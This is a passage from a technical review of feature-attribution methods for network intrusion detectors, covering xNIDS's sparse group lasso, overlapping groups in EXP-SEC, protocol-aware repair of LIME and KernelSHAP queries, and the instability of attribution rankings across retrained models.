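Wei, Li and colleagues (2023) object to LEMNA in *xNIDS*, their work on intrusion detectors (programs that flag attacks in network traffic). They point out that neighbouring columns of a packet header may have little in common. One column may record whether a packet uses the transport protocol TCP, and the next whether it uses UDP instead. A packet can't use both, so there is no reason to expect the two columns to contribute equally.

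In a TCP packet, LEMNA's fused lasso can rank the UDP column high just because it sits next to the TCP column. LEMNA makes its perturbed copies by setting features to zero. The UDP column is already zero, so it is zero in every copy and the outputs contain no information about its coefficient. The fused lasso then favours a value between the coefficients of the two neighbouring columns.

Wei and colleagues' method, xNIDS, uses the sparse group lasso instead, which takes a list of groups and ignores the order of the columns:

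$$\min_\beta\ \frac{1}{2n}\lVert y-X\beta\rVert_2^2+(1-\alpha)\lambda\sum_{q=1}^{Q}\sqrt{p_q}\,\lVert\beta_q\rVert_2+\alpha\lambda\lVert\beta\rVert_1$$

The first term measures the linear model's fit and grows with its squared error. Each row of *X* is one of *n* perturbed samples, and *y* holds the detector's outputs for them.

The second term is the group penalty. *β_q* holds the coefficients of group *q*, *p_q* is the number of columns in the group, and ‖*β_q*‖₂ is the length of *β_q*, the square root of the sum of its squared coefficients. The penalty rises at a constant rate with this length, even near zero, so a group stays at zero unless including it improves the fit by more than the penalty it adds. Once a group is included, this penalty no longer forces individual members to zero. If one member has a coefficient of 0.5, raising another from 0 to 0.01 increases the length by only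 0.0001.

The third term is the feature penalty, which adds up the absolute values of all coefficients. The same change from 0 to 0.01 increases this sum by the full 0.01, so a feature that contributes little can drop out while the rest of its group stays. Wei and colleagues set *λ*, the overall strength of the penalties, to 0.2 and *α* to 0.05, which puts 95% of the weight on the group penalty.

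Neither penalty includes the absolute differences between adjacent columns' coefficients, which the fused lasso adds up and penalizes. Coefficients of 0.6 for TCP and −0.6 for UDP therefore give the same penalty as 0.6 for both, whereas in the fused lasso the opposite signs would add 1.2 to that sum.

The factor √*p_q* stops long fields from entering the model more easily than short ones. Suppose the columns are uncorrelated, each has a variance of 1, and without penalties every column in a group would have the same coefficient *b*. The group then stays in the model only if *b* exceeds *λ*, whatever its length. Without the factor, a four-byte address would need a *b* of only 0.105 at these settings, while a two-byte port would need 0.144.

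If Wei and colleagues know how the detector groups its inputs, they use those groups. If they don't, but have suitable traffic data, they cluster the columns by correlation. If they have neither, they treat each column as its own group, and the two penalties add up to *λ*|*βⱼ*|, the ordinary lasso penalty. Every column belongs to exactly one group. Groups taken from the detector or from clustering may not match header fields.

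Many detectors also use earlier packets to evaluate the current one, so xNIDS gives selected past inputs their own coefficients and repeats the groups for each. With two groups per packet, five past packets and the current one make 12 groups. The explanation can then keep the source address of an earlier packet and drop that of the current one.

### An address group and a port group

Suppose the four bytes of an address form one group and the two bytes of a port form another. If the columns are uncorrelated and have a variance of 1, the solution takes two steps. The first moves every coefficient towards zero by *αλ* = 0.01, stopping at zero. The second multiplies each group by

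$$\max\left(0,\ 1-\frac{(1-\alpha)\lambda\sqrt{p_q}}{\lVert\tilde\beta_q\rVert_2}\right)$$

where $\tilde\beta_q$ holds the group's coefficients after the first step. The table compares the result with the ordinary lasso at the same *λ*:

| Byte | No penalty | Ordinary lasso | Sparse group lasso |
|---|---|---|---|
| Address, first | 0.400 | 0.200 | 0.067 |
| Address, second | 0.180 | 0 | 0.029 |
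| Address, third | 0.180 | 0 | 0.029 |
| Address, fourth | 0.005 | 0 | 0 |
| Port, first | 0.250 | 0.050 | 0 |
| Port, second | 0.020 | 0 | 0 |

After the first step, the address has the coefficients (0.39, 0.17, 0.17, 0), with a length of 0.458. This exceeds 0.19 × √4 = 0.38, so the address stays, but its coefficients shrink to 17% of their size. The port has the coefficients (0.24, 0.01), with a length of 0.240. This is less than 0.19 × √2 = 0.269, so the whole port drops out.

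The port's first byte has the second-largest coefficient before the penalties, but grouping removes it because the other port byte adds almost nothing. That may be a mistake, because the first byte alone shows whether a port number is below 1,024, the range for standard services, and a detector could well rely on that. The ordinary lasso would have kept this byte but dropped two address bytes that may matter together with the first address byte. Which explanation is better depends on the detector.

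xNIDS rescales the coefficients and ranks the columns, without a separate score for each group. Qin, Sloan and colleagues (2026), in *LEMON*, use the same kind of penalty to explain models that combine images, text and tables, and they do score each group, by the length of its coefficient vector. For the address, that would be 0.078. If all coefficients are equal, a four-byte field scores 1.4 times as much as a two-byte field by length and twice as much by sum. A length therefore still favours long fields, but less than a sum does.

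### Tests on four detectors

Wei and colleagues compared xNIDS with LIME, SHAP, LEMNA, integrated gradients, and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which traces a network's output back to its inputs one layer at a time. They explained the outputs of four detectors. Kitsune detects unusual traffic, ODDS detects bots in sequences of 30 web requests, and RNN-IDS and AE-IDS classify records from a public intrusion dataset.

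In their deletion test, they changed up to ten of the highest-ranked features. For attacks, they set the features to zero. For harmless traffic, they copied the values from the most similar attack, because zeros rarely turned a harmless verdict into an alarm. The table shows the area under the resulting curve, where lower is better:

| Detector | xNIDS | LRP | LIME | Integrated gradients | SHAP | LEMNA |
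|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitsune | 0.316 | 0.409 | 0.509 | 0.608 | 0.643 | 0.830 |
| ODDS | 0.325 | 0.427 | 0.531 | 0.618 | 0.578 | 0.856 |
| RNN-IDS | 0.430 | 0.507 | 0.770 | 0.690 | 0.593 | 0.525 |
| AE-IDS | 0.331 | 0.438 | 0.521 | 0.623 | 0.593 | 0.748 |

They also measured sparsity (how many scores are close to zero) and stability (the share of top-ranked features that stay the same when the method runs again on the same input). Higher is better for both. The stability comparison leaves out integrated gradients and LRP, which give the same result every time.

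| Detector | Sparsity, xNIDS | Sparsity, best other method | Stability, xNIDS | Stability, best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitsune | 0.774 | 0.685 (SHAP) | 0.850 | 0.563 (SHAP) |
| ODDS | 0.814 | 0.762 (LIME) | 0.830 | 0.640 (LIME) |
| RNN-IDS | 0.775 | 0.745 (LIME) | 0.914 | 0.482 (SHAP) |
| AE-IDS | 0.806 | 0.760 (SHAP) | 0.807 | 0.543 (SHAP) |

xNIDS came first throughout, but grouping is only one possible reason. LRP came second in the deletion test on every detector, and it uses no groups at all. The sparsity results depend partly on settings. Wei and colleagues tuned *λ* for xNIDS, and a larger *λ* produces more zeros, whereas they allowed LIME to select as many features as the input had.

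The comparison also put LEMNA at a disadvantage. Wei and colleagues used the threshold of 0.0001 that Guo and colleagues had chosen for machine code, reasoning that traffic features are dependent too. But Guo and colleagues recommend a looser threshold when neighbouring features are less closely related, which is how Wei and colleagues describe header columns. The tight threshold forces nearly equal coefficients on columns that may be unrelated, so LEMNA's poor results are weak evidence of how it would perform with a suitable setting.

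The biggest complication is how the methods treat past inputs. xNIDS first looks for a short history that keeps the detector's output within 0.01 of its original value. Where it can identify hosts and protocols, it also discards irrelevant past packets. It then perturbs recent inputs more often than older ones. The other methods explained only the current input. Wei and colleagues themselves estimate that the current input contains enough information for a proper explanation in only 64% to 74% of attacks. It is not enough, for example, when a scan probes a network with several protocols, because each packet uses only one of them.

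An ablation, in which the researchers remove one component and repeat the test, could have separated the two changes. Wei and colleagues report none in the main text or appendix. They could have run one by keeping the same samples and setting *α* to 1, which removes the group penalty. That value was within the range they searched when tuning the method. They say that using the detectors' own groups improved performance, but they give no figures. They credit the stability to both the groups and the focus on recent inputs.

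LEMON's results give some reason to doubt that a group penalty alone produces stability. Over repeated runs, the rank correlation of its scores was 0.68 for one image-and-text model and 0.60 for another. A Shapley-based method without the penalty reached 0.72 and 0.69. The evidence is weak because Qin and colleagues put 90% of the weight on the feature penalty and did not test LEMON without the group penalty.

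The experiments also provide little evidence about header fields. Kitsune's 115 inputs are 23 traffic statistics computed over each of five time windows, not bytes from a header. ODDS uses five features per web request. For these detectors, a group is a set of related statistics or request features, so the results don't show whether grouping the bytes of an address or a port improves an explanation.

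### From important fields to firewall rules

Scoring whole fields has a practical advantage in xNIDS, which turns its explanations into firewall rules. A rule that blocks one host needs its complete address, and a rule that blocks a network needs the first part of the address. A high score for only the third byte of an address is not enough to write either rule. For example, xNIDS produces a rule for a flood of connection requests that specifies the two addresses, the protocol and the relevant TCP flag.

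At the middle of three levels of strictness, the rules blocked 95.7% of malicious traffic on average and let 98.5% of harmless traffic through. These figures depend on more than the quality of the explanations, because xNIDS also decides whether a rule should cover one host or several by counting how many packets share an address, a port or a protocol. Those counts may contribute as much to the rules' usefulness as the feature scores do.

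### Overlapping and weighted groups

Different methods can give considerably different explanations of intrusion detectors. Kumar and Thing (2024), in *Evaluating The Explainability of State-of-the-Art…*, found conflicting explanations for most of the detectors they studied. Their later method, EXP-SEC, changes how the feature groups work.

In xNIDS, a column can belong to only one group, but a source address fits into at least two. It identifies one end of a connection when grouped with the source port, and shows which two hosts are communicating when grouped with the destination address. Kumar and Thing (2026), in *Explaining Intrusion Alert Decisions…*, allow groups to overlap and some groups to be more important than others. EXP-SEC also isolates the packets that probably caused an alert and translates the scores into terms that security analysts use.

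Listing the source address in both groups would not work well with the penalty in xNIDS. If the fit drops the pair of addresses, it sets the source address's coefficient to zero, even if the group for the source end of the connection stays, leaving only the source port in that group. A standard remedy is to split the coefficient of a shared column into one part per group and penalise the parts separately. The column then stays in the model as long as one of its groups does.

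But the split is not unique. A coefficient of 0.4 for an address byte could be 0.4 in one group and 0 in the other, or 0.2 in each. The linear model makes the same predictions either way, so the penalty alone determines which group gets the credit. *Bridging extrinsic and intrinsic variable importance* (Zhao and Williamson, 2026) reports a related problem with a different measure, the increase in prediction error when a model lacks a group. In one simulation, three groups share the features that predict the outcome. Removing any of the three removes the same information, so all get the same score and their separate contributions can't be distinguished.

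Weights give the analyst further influence over the result. In the address and port example, the port dropped out with a weight of √2 (about 1.41), but it would stay with any weight below 1.26, given the same detector and samples. If the weights reflect what analysts already believe about an attack, the explanation will tend to agree with those beliefs.

### Measures that assume groups

Kumar and Thing report that EXP-SEC outperforms xNIDS on measures that assess whole groups and account for overlap. The two perform similarly on the conventional single-feature measures (the deletion test, sparsity and stability).

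A simple detector shows how the two kinds of measure can disagree. Suppose half of its output comes from the first byte of an address and half from the first byte of a port. One explanation lists only these two bytes. Another lists all four address bytes and then both port bytes. Three possible measures rank them differently:

| Measure | Two bytes listed | Both fields listed |
|---|---|---|
| Area under the curve when deleting single bytes (lower is better) | 0.17 | 0.42 |
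| Share of the relevant fields listed in full (higher is better) | 0 | 1 |
| Deletions needed to reach zero when deleting whole fields (lower is better) | 2 | 2 |

The first measure penalises the longer list for including bytes that the detector ignores, while the second rewards it for including them. The third gives both explanations the same score because both identify the right fields.

A method may therefore lead on group-level measures because it selects columns by the same groups that the measures use, even if the detector doesn't combine those columns. The similar results on single features are easier to interpret, and suggest that the more complicated groups did not make the explanations less faithful. But they are no evidence that EXP-SEC identifies the detector's important inputs better than xNIDS does.

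Group-level measures are still reasonable when people act on groups, as they do when they block an address. The groups should then come from the protocol's specification or the analysts' tasks, and the researchers should fix them before running either method. They could run the deletion test on whole fields, using replacement values that form valid records. A useful control would be to shuffle the columns between groups while keeping the group sizes the same. If a method scored just as well when both it and the measure used the shuffled groups, the score would reflect grouping itself rather than knowledge of network traffic.

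## Intrusion detectors explained with valid traffic records only

Valid records matter for computing an explanation as well as for testing one. LIME and KernelSHAP give a detector altered records, some of which describe traffic that can't exist. *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues, 2026) sets out rules that real records obey and adapts four attribution methods to follow them. If columns in an altered record contradict each other, the adapted LIME and KernelSHAP fix the contradiction before giving the record to the detector.

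The detectors in this audit take one row of statistics per connection as input, rather than raw bytes. For example, the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity's *IDS 2018* page describes a dataset with 80 features, computed from the traffic of an organisation with 420 machines and 30 servers while 50 other machines attacked it.

### Rules and repairs

The audit uses four kinds of rule:

- *Domain rules*: durations and packet counts can't be negative, and the one-hot protocol columns must form one of the allowed patterns.
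- *Order rules*: the maximum packet length must be at least the mean, and the mean at least the minimum. The standard deviation can't exceed the range.
- *Protocol gates*: if the protocol isn't TCP, the columns for TCP-only flags must be zero.
- *Derived fields*: a column calculated from other columns must match them. If the record stores the range of packet lengths, it must equal the maximum minus the minimum.

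Ordinary LIME can break all four. According to its documentation, LIME draws each numeric column from a normal distribution with that column's mean and standard deviation, and it treats every column as numeric unless the user declares it categorical. The table uses invented numbers to show what could happen to a UDP record if nobody declares the protocol columns categorical. Most of the columns are listed in Fraunhofer FKIE's *cse cic ids2018*, and the range is the audit's example of a derived field.

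| Column | Original record | LIME's copy | Repaired copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol is TCP | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Protocol is UDP | 1 | 0.7 | 1 |
| Packets with the SYN flag (TCP only) | 0 | 1.2 | 0 |
| Minimum packet length | 60 | 180 | 180 |
| Mean packet length | 100 | 410 | 300 |
| Maximum packet length | 140 | 300 | 410 |
| Standard deviation of length | 30 | 260 | 230 |
| Range of length | 80 | 90 | 230 |

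El-Mahmoud and colleagues don't publish the exact repair for each dataset. The last column is based on the assumption that the routine sets the larger protocol value to 1 and sorts the three lengths, then caps the standard deviation at the range, sets the SYN count to zero and recalculates the range.

The repaired copy obeys the rules, but no set of packets could produce it. A standard deviation can't exceed about 71% of the range, so the limit here is 163, and the copy has 230. El-Mahmoud and colleagues distinguish among records that obey the declared rules, records that resemble real data, and records that some actual traffic would produce. They enforce only the declared rules in their experiments, so a missing rule can let impossible records through. For instance, the 2018 dataset also stores the variance of packet length, and a repair that lowers the standard deviation without updating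 the variance makes the two inconsistent.

The adapted LIME avoids some repairs by sampling each group of discrete columns as a unit. It draws a protocol from the training data, then fills every other discrete group with a complete pattern from records that use that protocol. A one-hot category therefore never has two values at once. But the method draws these other groups separately, so two categories can form a pair that never occurs in the data. The continuous columns still get random noise, and the repair routine corrects them afterwards.

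### Detectors that agree on every valid record

By the audit's theorem, an explainer that queries only valid records produces the same explanation for any two models that agree on those records. The proof follows the queries in order. With the same random seed, the explainer's first query is the same for both models. The queried record is valid, so both models return the same output, and the second query is therefore also the same. This continues until the explainer stops and calculates the same scores from the same outputs.

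Lin and colleagues proved a similar result for conditional scores, but this theorem needs only a list of rules, not the distribution of the data. It also covers fidelity tests, which query the model too.

For the theorem to apply, the models must agree on every quantity the explainer takes from them, which may be slopes rather than outputs. Suppose valid records always have *b* = 0. The models *f*(*a*, *b*) = 0 and *g*(*a*, *b*) = *b* then give the same output for every valid record, but their slopes with respect to *b* are 0 and 1. Integrated gradients uses slopes, so the theorem doesn't guarantee these models the same explanation.

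When an explainer sometimes queries invalid records, El-Mahmoud and colleagues bound the effect. Let Λ be the probability that a run includes at least one invalid query. For models *f* and *g* that agree on valid records,

$$P(\text{the explanations differ})\le\min\{\Lambda_f,\Lambda_g\}$$

if both runs use the same random seed. The bound is useful only when invalid queries are extremely rare. LIME makes 5,000 copies by default, and if one in a thousand broke a rule, 99.3% of runs would include at least one. The audit doesn't measure how often any of its methods break the rules.

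A small case shows what the guarantee does to the scores. One detector flags any record with a SYN flag, and another flags a record only if it has a SYN flag and uses TCP. They agree on all valid records, because only TCP records can have the flag. Suppose KernelSHAP explains a TCP record with one SYN flag by comparing it with a harmless UDP record. The adapted version computes

$$v_{\text{rep}}(S)=\mathbb{E}_B\bigl[f\bigl(\Pi(x_S,B_{\bar S})\bigr)\bigr]$$

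where *B* is a harmless record and Π is the repair routine. The scores are:

| Detector | Ordinary: protocol | Ordinary: SYN count | With repair: protocol | With repair: SYN count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags any record with SYN | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Flags only TCP records with SYN | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The difference comes from the coalition in which only the SYN count is known. Ordinary KernelSHAP builds a UDP record with a SYN flag, and the first detector raises an alert on this record while the second doesn't. The repair removes the SYN flag, so neither detector raises an alert. The protocol column then gets half the credit in the first detector's explanation, although that detector never uses the column.

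The explanation of a model also depends on which column the routine changes to repair a record. If the routine kept the flag and changed the protocol to TCP, the SYN count would get the full score for both detectors. This repair would also satisfy the theorem. El-Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that the repair defines a new game, because it can change columns that the coalition was supposed to hold fixed.

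### Which methods enforce the rules

Only two of the adapted procedures repair each record before the model scores it:

| Method | What the audit changes | Do all queries obey the declared rules? |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | Samples discrete groups whole and repairs every copy | Yes |
| KernelSHAP | Takes missing values from harmless records and repairs every mixture | Yes |
| TreeSHAP and DeepSHAP | Use harmless records as the background | No guarantee |
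| Integrated gradients | Starts from a training record near the decision boundary and never gives a category a fractional value | No guarantee |
| DeepLIFT | Compares the input with a training record near the decision boundary | No guarantee |

The adapted version of integrated gradients moves the continuous columns in a straight line, then switches each discrete group to its new value in one step. The straight line can't break a linear rule such as maximum ≥ mean if both ends obey it, but it can break a rule that depends on the protocol. For example, if the path starts at a UDP record and ends at a TCP record with a SYN flag, the SYN count rises while the protocol is still UDP. Starting from a record with the same protocol would prevent this, but the audit doesn't report whether the protocols had to match.

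Switching a group in one step also makes its score depend on the order in which groups are switched. If an alert requires two categories to match and neither does at the start, the category that switches last gets all the credit. This method uses only one fixed order, whereas a Shapley value averages over all possible orders.

DeepLIFT compares a network's internal activations for the input with those for a reference record, and passes the differences back to the input columns. It doesn't need any records between the input and the reference. But two networks with the same outputs can have different internal activations, so they may get different DeepLIFT scores.

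### Repeatability and fidelity

El-Mahmoud and colleagues tested SHAP and LIME on a neural network, a random forest and XGBoost (boosted trees). They tested integrated gradients and DeepLIFT only on the neural network. They ran an ordinary and an adapted version of each method on four public datasets.

They measured repeatability as the overlap between the top-ranked features in repeated runs, where 1 means identical sets. For fidelity, they replaced top-ranked features with their average values and correlated the size of the scores with the resulting change in the prediction. The results for LIME were:

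| Dataset and model | Repeatability, ordinary | Repeatability, adapted | Fidelity, ordinary | Fidelity, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSL-KDD, neural network | 0.17 | 0.52 | −0.05 | 0.20 |
| NSL-KDD, random forest | 0.23 | 0.74 | 0.18 | 0.66 |
| NSL-KDD, XGBoost | 0.15 | 0.62 | 0.14 | 0.38 |
| CIC-IDS-2017, neural network | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.50 | −0.05 |
| CIC-IDS-2017, random forest | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.31 | 0.39 |
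| CIC-IDS-2017, XGBoost | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| UNSW-NB15, neural network | 1.00 | 0.48 | 0.19 | −0.14 |
| UNSW-NB15, random forest | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| UNSW-NB15, XGBoost | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018, neural network | 1.00 | 0.39 | 0.49 | −0.30 |
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018, random forest | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018, XGBoost | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.31 | −0.07 |

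The audit emphasises the six settings in which ordinary LIME was perfectly repeatable and the adapted version averaged only 0.575. In the other six, the adapted version was more repeatable every time, averaging 0.58 compared with 0.31 for ordinary LIME. The adapted version was therefore about equally repeatable in both groups, and the difference between them came from ordinary LIME. Six perfect scores are surprising for a method that relies on random samples. A fixed random seed could produce them, but the audit doesn't report its seeds.

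The fidelity measure changed sign in 5 of the 12 comparisons, going from positive to negative in 4 of them. Like the deletion test, this measure can create invalid records. For instance, replacing an unusually high maximum length with the dataset's average can put the maximum below the connection's own mean length. The measure can therefore favour explanations computed from similar invalid records, so the sign changes don't show that the adapted explanations are worse.

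For the neural network, the average ranking by fidelity also changed. SHAP stayed first and LIME last, but integrated gradients and DeepLIFT swapped places, with integrated gradients falling from 0.57 to 0.43 and DeepLIFT rising from 0.51 to 0.54. Neither of these two methods uses the repair routine, so the swap reflects the new reference record and, for integrated gradients, the new path.

The reference record also seems to explain the biggest gains in another test. The researchers attacked the neural network with small changes meant to cause errors, repaired the attacked records, and compared the explanations before and after. Averaged over attack strengths, the cosine similarity (1 if the scores point in the same direction) rose from −0.02 to 0.45 for DeepLIFT and from 0.21 to 0.41 for integrated gradients. It fell from 0.15 to 0.13 for LIME, which does repair its queries, and from 0.22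 to 0.12 for SHAP.

Some evidence also suggests that the adapted LIME misses features that matter in practice. The audit uses a predefined list of six to eight relevant features for each type of attack in CSE-CIC-IDS2018. On average, the adapted LIME's top 15 features for the neural network included 6.4% of the listed features, whereas 15 features chosen at random from 80 would include about 19%. The audit doesn't report the same average for ordinary LIME, so the adaptation may not be the cause.

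The adapted LIME took about 1.7 seconds per explanation, 14 to 18 times as long as the ordinary version.

### Separating the effect of grouping

These results don't show how much grouping contributed, because the adapted LIME samples whole categories, matches them to a protocol and repairs the copies all at once. The tests of xNIDS had the same problem. El-Mahmoud and colleagues say that future work should separate sampling, reference selection and repair.

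Separating the effects of grouping and repair in LIME would take four versions with the same number of perturbed copies and the same random seeds: ordinary sampling, whole-group sampling without repair, separate sampling with repair, and whole-group sampling with repair. Comparing the first two would show the effect of grouping alone. The fidelity test would need valid replacement records in all four versions.

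*An Investigation of Feature-Grouping for Robust SHAP Explanations in IoT Intrusion Detection* (2025), a paper from the ITNAC telecommunications conference, deals more directly with grouping features in SHAP explanations for intrusion detectors that protect connected devices.

### Whole groups or repaired columns

Grouping and repair prevent different off-data inputs. The comparison below assumes that the method copies a whole group from one real record, and that the repair uses only the kinds of rule described in the audit:

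| Off-data input | Copying whole groups | Repairing columns |
|---|---|---|
| A record that is both TCP and UDP | Prevented if the protocol columns are one group | Prevented |
| A UDP record with SYN flags | Prevented only if protocol and flags share a group | Prevented |
| A mean length above the maximum | Prevented if the length statistics are one group | Prevented |
| A standard deviation too large for the range | Prevented if the length statistics are one group | Prevented only by a stricter rule |
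| An address with bytes from two hosts | Prevented if the address is one group | Not prevented |
| A real address with a port it never uses | Prevented only if address and port share a group | Not prevented |

Protocol rules can't detect the mixed addresses in the two-host example, because any four bytes form a well-formed address. Rules work best where a protocol or a formula forbids a combination. Copying a whole group also preserves patterns that nobody has written down, but only inside the group.

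Enforcing every rule by grouping alone could require very large groups. In CSE-CIC-IDS2018, 12 columns count flags that only TCP uses. To rule out every UDP record with such a flag, an analyst would have to group all 12 with the protocol, and the group score wouldn't show which flag mattered. Repair keeps a separate score for each column but can shift credit between columns, as it did for the SYN count and the protocol.

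The packet-length statistics are better suited to grouping because they all summarise the same packets. Jullum and colleagues suggest group scores for models with many columns engineered from a few data sources. An analyst could copy the length statistics together and use a protocol gate for the flags. This would avoid the impossible standard deviation without merging the flags.

A third approach is to learn which values go together. In *HiFi-XAI*, Awasthi, Vediya and colleagues (2026) find training records similar to the one being explained, fit a mixture of five normal distributions to them, and draw missing values from the mixture. They report that their method identified more influential features than SHAP and LIME for five detectors on two datasets. The method needs no list of rules, and values based on similar records should conflict less often than values drawn from the whole dataset.

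However, the published algorithm doesn't match the paper's definition of the conditional value function. It draws complete records from the mixture without using the coalition's known values, then overwrites the known columns with those values. If the maximum packet length is known and the mean is missing, the drawn mean can be larger than the known maximum.

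## Correlated columns and retrained models

Every explanation so far describes one fixed model. When a developer retrains a detector on the same data, its accuracy may barely change while the attribution scores of its correlated columns change a lot. A group score can be steadier because it depends less on which column in the group the new model relies on.

### How the first split decides the ranking

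Suppose a dataset of network connections has a column for packets sent and another for bytes sent. The two have a correlation of 0.9 and are equally useful for spotting attacks. A developer trains boosted trees on the data twice, changing only the random seed.

Boosting builds trees one after another, and each tree is trained to correct the errors left by the earlier ones. For the first split, the algorithm chooses the one that reduces the error most. Splitting on packets reduces the error almost as much as splitting on bytes, so the choice depends on the random sample of rows and columns used to build the tree.

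If the first split uses packets, the first tree removes much of the error that packets can explain, which includes most of what bytes could have explained. With both columns scaled to a variance of 1, the part of bytes that packets doesn't predict has a variance of only 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. Bytes is therefore at a disadvantage in the later trees, and packets gets most of the splits and importance. With the other seed, the first split may use bytes, which reverses the ranking.

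Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, turn this argument into a formula. With *T* single-split trees and a correlation of *ρ*, the column chosen for the first split gets *T*/(2 − *ρ*²) splits and the other gets (1 − *ρ*²)*T*/(2 − *ρ*²). For 100 trees and a correlation of 0.9, the columns get 84 and 16 splits, a ratio of 5.3. The ratios they measured in XGBoost models were much smaller, at 2.0 for single-split trees, 1.3 for trees three levels deep and 1.9 for six levels. Even a ratio of 1.3 can reverse a ranking. The measured ratios are smaller partly because a single split captures only about 64% of the variance of a normally distributed column, which leaves some of the shared signal for the other column.

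### Faithful, stable and complete rankings

Caraker and colleagues prove that no ranking method can fully avoid this problem. They rank columns by global importance, such as the average absolute SHAP value over a dataset, and define three properties:

- *Faithful*: if one column is more important than another in a model, the ranking puts it higher.
- *Stable*: the ranking is the same for every model that the training could produce.
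- *Complete*: the ranking puts one column of every pair above the other, with no ties.

Now suppose that packets is more important in one trained model and bytes in another. A complete ranking must put one of them higher, say packets. If the ranking is stable, packets is also higher for the second model. But bytes is more important in that model, so the ranking isn't faithful to it. So no ranking can be complete, stable and faithful.

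The proof is short because stability is defined so strictly that a single reversal between two models violates it. Caraker and colleagues show that the order reverses in half of all models if the two columns have interchangeable roles in the data, the training method treats all columns alike, and exact ties don't occur.

Correlation alone is not enough to make two columns swap rank when a model is retrained. In a dataset of 32,581 loans from the lender Lending Club, the borrower's age and the length of their credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but age was about three times as important and the order was stable across models. It is less clear how different two columns have to be for their order to stay stable. In a simulation with a correlation of 0.9 and a difference of 0.2 between the columns' true coefficients, the ranking flipped 48% of the time. In a finer version of the simulation,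 with the same correlation and difference, it never flipped.

To see how common the problem is, Caraker and colleagues trained 20 XGBoost models with different seeds on each of 77 public datasets. They looked at pairs of columns with an absolute correlation above 0.5. If more than 10% of the models disagreed with the majority about the order of at least one such pair, they counted the dataset as unstable. By this measure, 52 datasets (68%) were unstable, made up of 12 of the 34 with fewer than 20 columns and 40 of the 43 with 20 or more.

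Unstable pairs are therefore common, but most of a dataset's ranking may still be reliable, because a single unstable pair, even one near the bottom, is enough to make the dataset count as unstable. Caraker and colleagues call 68% a lower bound because 20 models can miss an unstable pair. The test can also wrongly count a pair as unstable. A pair whose order reverses in only 5% of models has about an 8% chance of crossing the 10% threshold, and a wide dataset can contain many such pairs.

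### Two families of methods

Caraker and colleagues sort the achievable methods into two families. A ranking from a single model is faithful to that model and complete, but retraining can reverse it. A ranking from many models can be stable if it allows ties. Their method, DASH, averages each column's importance over models trained with different seeds. In a simulation with a correlation of 0.9, averaging over 25 models lowered the flip rate from 18.7% to 3.7%.

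The average importances of two interchangeable columns are exactly equal only if each column is chosen for the first split equally often. In practice, the analyst needs a rule for ties, such as treating two columns as tied if their averages differ by less than 1.96 standard errors. DASH also describes the models that the training method tends to produce, which may differ from the model in use. If the deployed detector relies on packets, an average that ties packets with bytes does not describe that detector correctly.

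The two families don't cover every possible output. Caraker and colleagues exclude methods that report intervals or probabilities, and they set aside rankings that don't depend on the models. Alphabetical order, for instance, is stable and complete, but for half the models it will put an interchangeable pair in the wrong order.

Grouping packets and bytes also gives up completeness, since the group score doesn't rank the two columns against each other. In this theory, the ranking of groups is stable mostly because Caraker and colleagues assume that columns in different groups are independent, and that a different winner in one group doesn't change the split counts of the other groups. The second assumption requires a model that is roughly additive across groups. In the formula above, the two split counts add up to *T* whichever column wins, so the pair's total importance would not depend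 on the seed.

The proof concerns single columns from different groups. Let Δ be the difference between two columns' average importances and *σ* the standard deviation of that difference from model to model. DASH needs about 2.71*σ*²/Δ² models to put the columns in the right order 95% of the time. If Δ is half of *σ*, that is 11 models.

### Why marginal scores can jump

Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Mutual information-based group explainers with coalition structure for machine learning model explanations*, study the size of the scores instead of their order, and their results don't depend on how the models were trained. They compare two models, *f* and *g*, by how much their predictions differ on real data. For Shapley values with the conditional value function, which draws missing columns in keeping with the known ones, they prove that

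$$\sum_j\mathbb{E}\bigl[(\phi_j(f)-\phi_j(g))^2\bigr]\le\mathbb{E}\bigl[(f(X)-g(X))^2\bigr]$$

Two models that make nearly the same predictions on the data have nearly the same conditional scores. Their marginal scores can still differ widely when columns are dependent, because these scores also use the models' outputs on inputs outside the data distribution, where the models may disagree completely.

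One of their examples has two columns that are almost equal, each with an average of 0. The models *x*₁ + *x*₂ and 2*x*₁ then make almost the same predictions. For *x*₁ = 1 and *x*₂ = 0.9, with a correlation close to 1, the scores are:

| Model | Prediction | Marginal scores | Conditional scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| *x*₁ + *x*₂ | 1.9 | 1.0 and 0.9 | 1.05 and 0.85 |
| 2*x*₁ | 2.0 | 2.0 and 0 | 1.10 and 0.90 |

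The prediction changes by 0.1, but the marginal score of each column changes by about 1. The group score changes only from 1.9 to 2.0.

Caraker and colleagues also prove that a ranking by conditional scores can flip when two columns have equal effects and interchangeable roles. The two results are compatible, because a tiny change can reverse the order of two nearly equal scores. Their experiments don't show how often this happens. They used a SHAP mode that fills in missing columns from background data, which they acknowledge isn't a true conditional method.

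### When grouping steadies the scores

Miroshnikov and colleagues point out that marginal and conditional group scores are equal when the groups are independent, so the marginal scores are as stable as the conditional ones. The inequality above therefore applies to the marginal scores too.

Summed scores are less reliable. Even when groups are independent, the marginal and conditional versions of a summed score are guaranteed to agree only if the model is also a sum of functions that each use one group. Miroshnikov and colleagues give the counterexample *f* = *x*₂*x*₃, where the first two columns form a group, the third is independent of both, and all three have mean 0. If *x*₁ and *x*₂ are almost equal, the pair's summed score is half the prediction under the marginal function but about a third under the conditional one. The pair's group score is half the prediction under both.

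Groups are seldom fully independent in practice, so their marginal and conditional scores are usually only approximately equal, and the marginal scores can still depend on inputs outside the data distribution.

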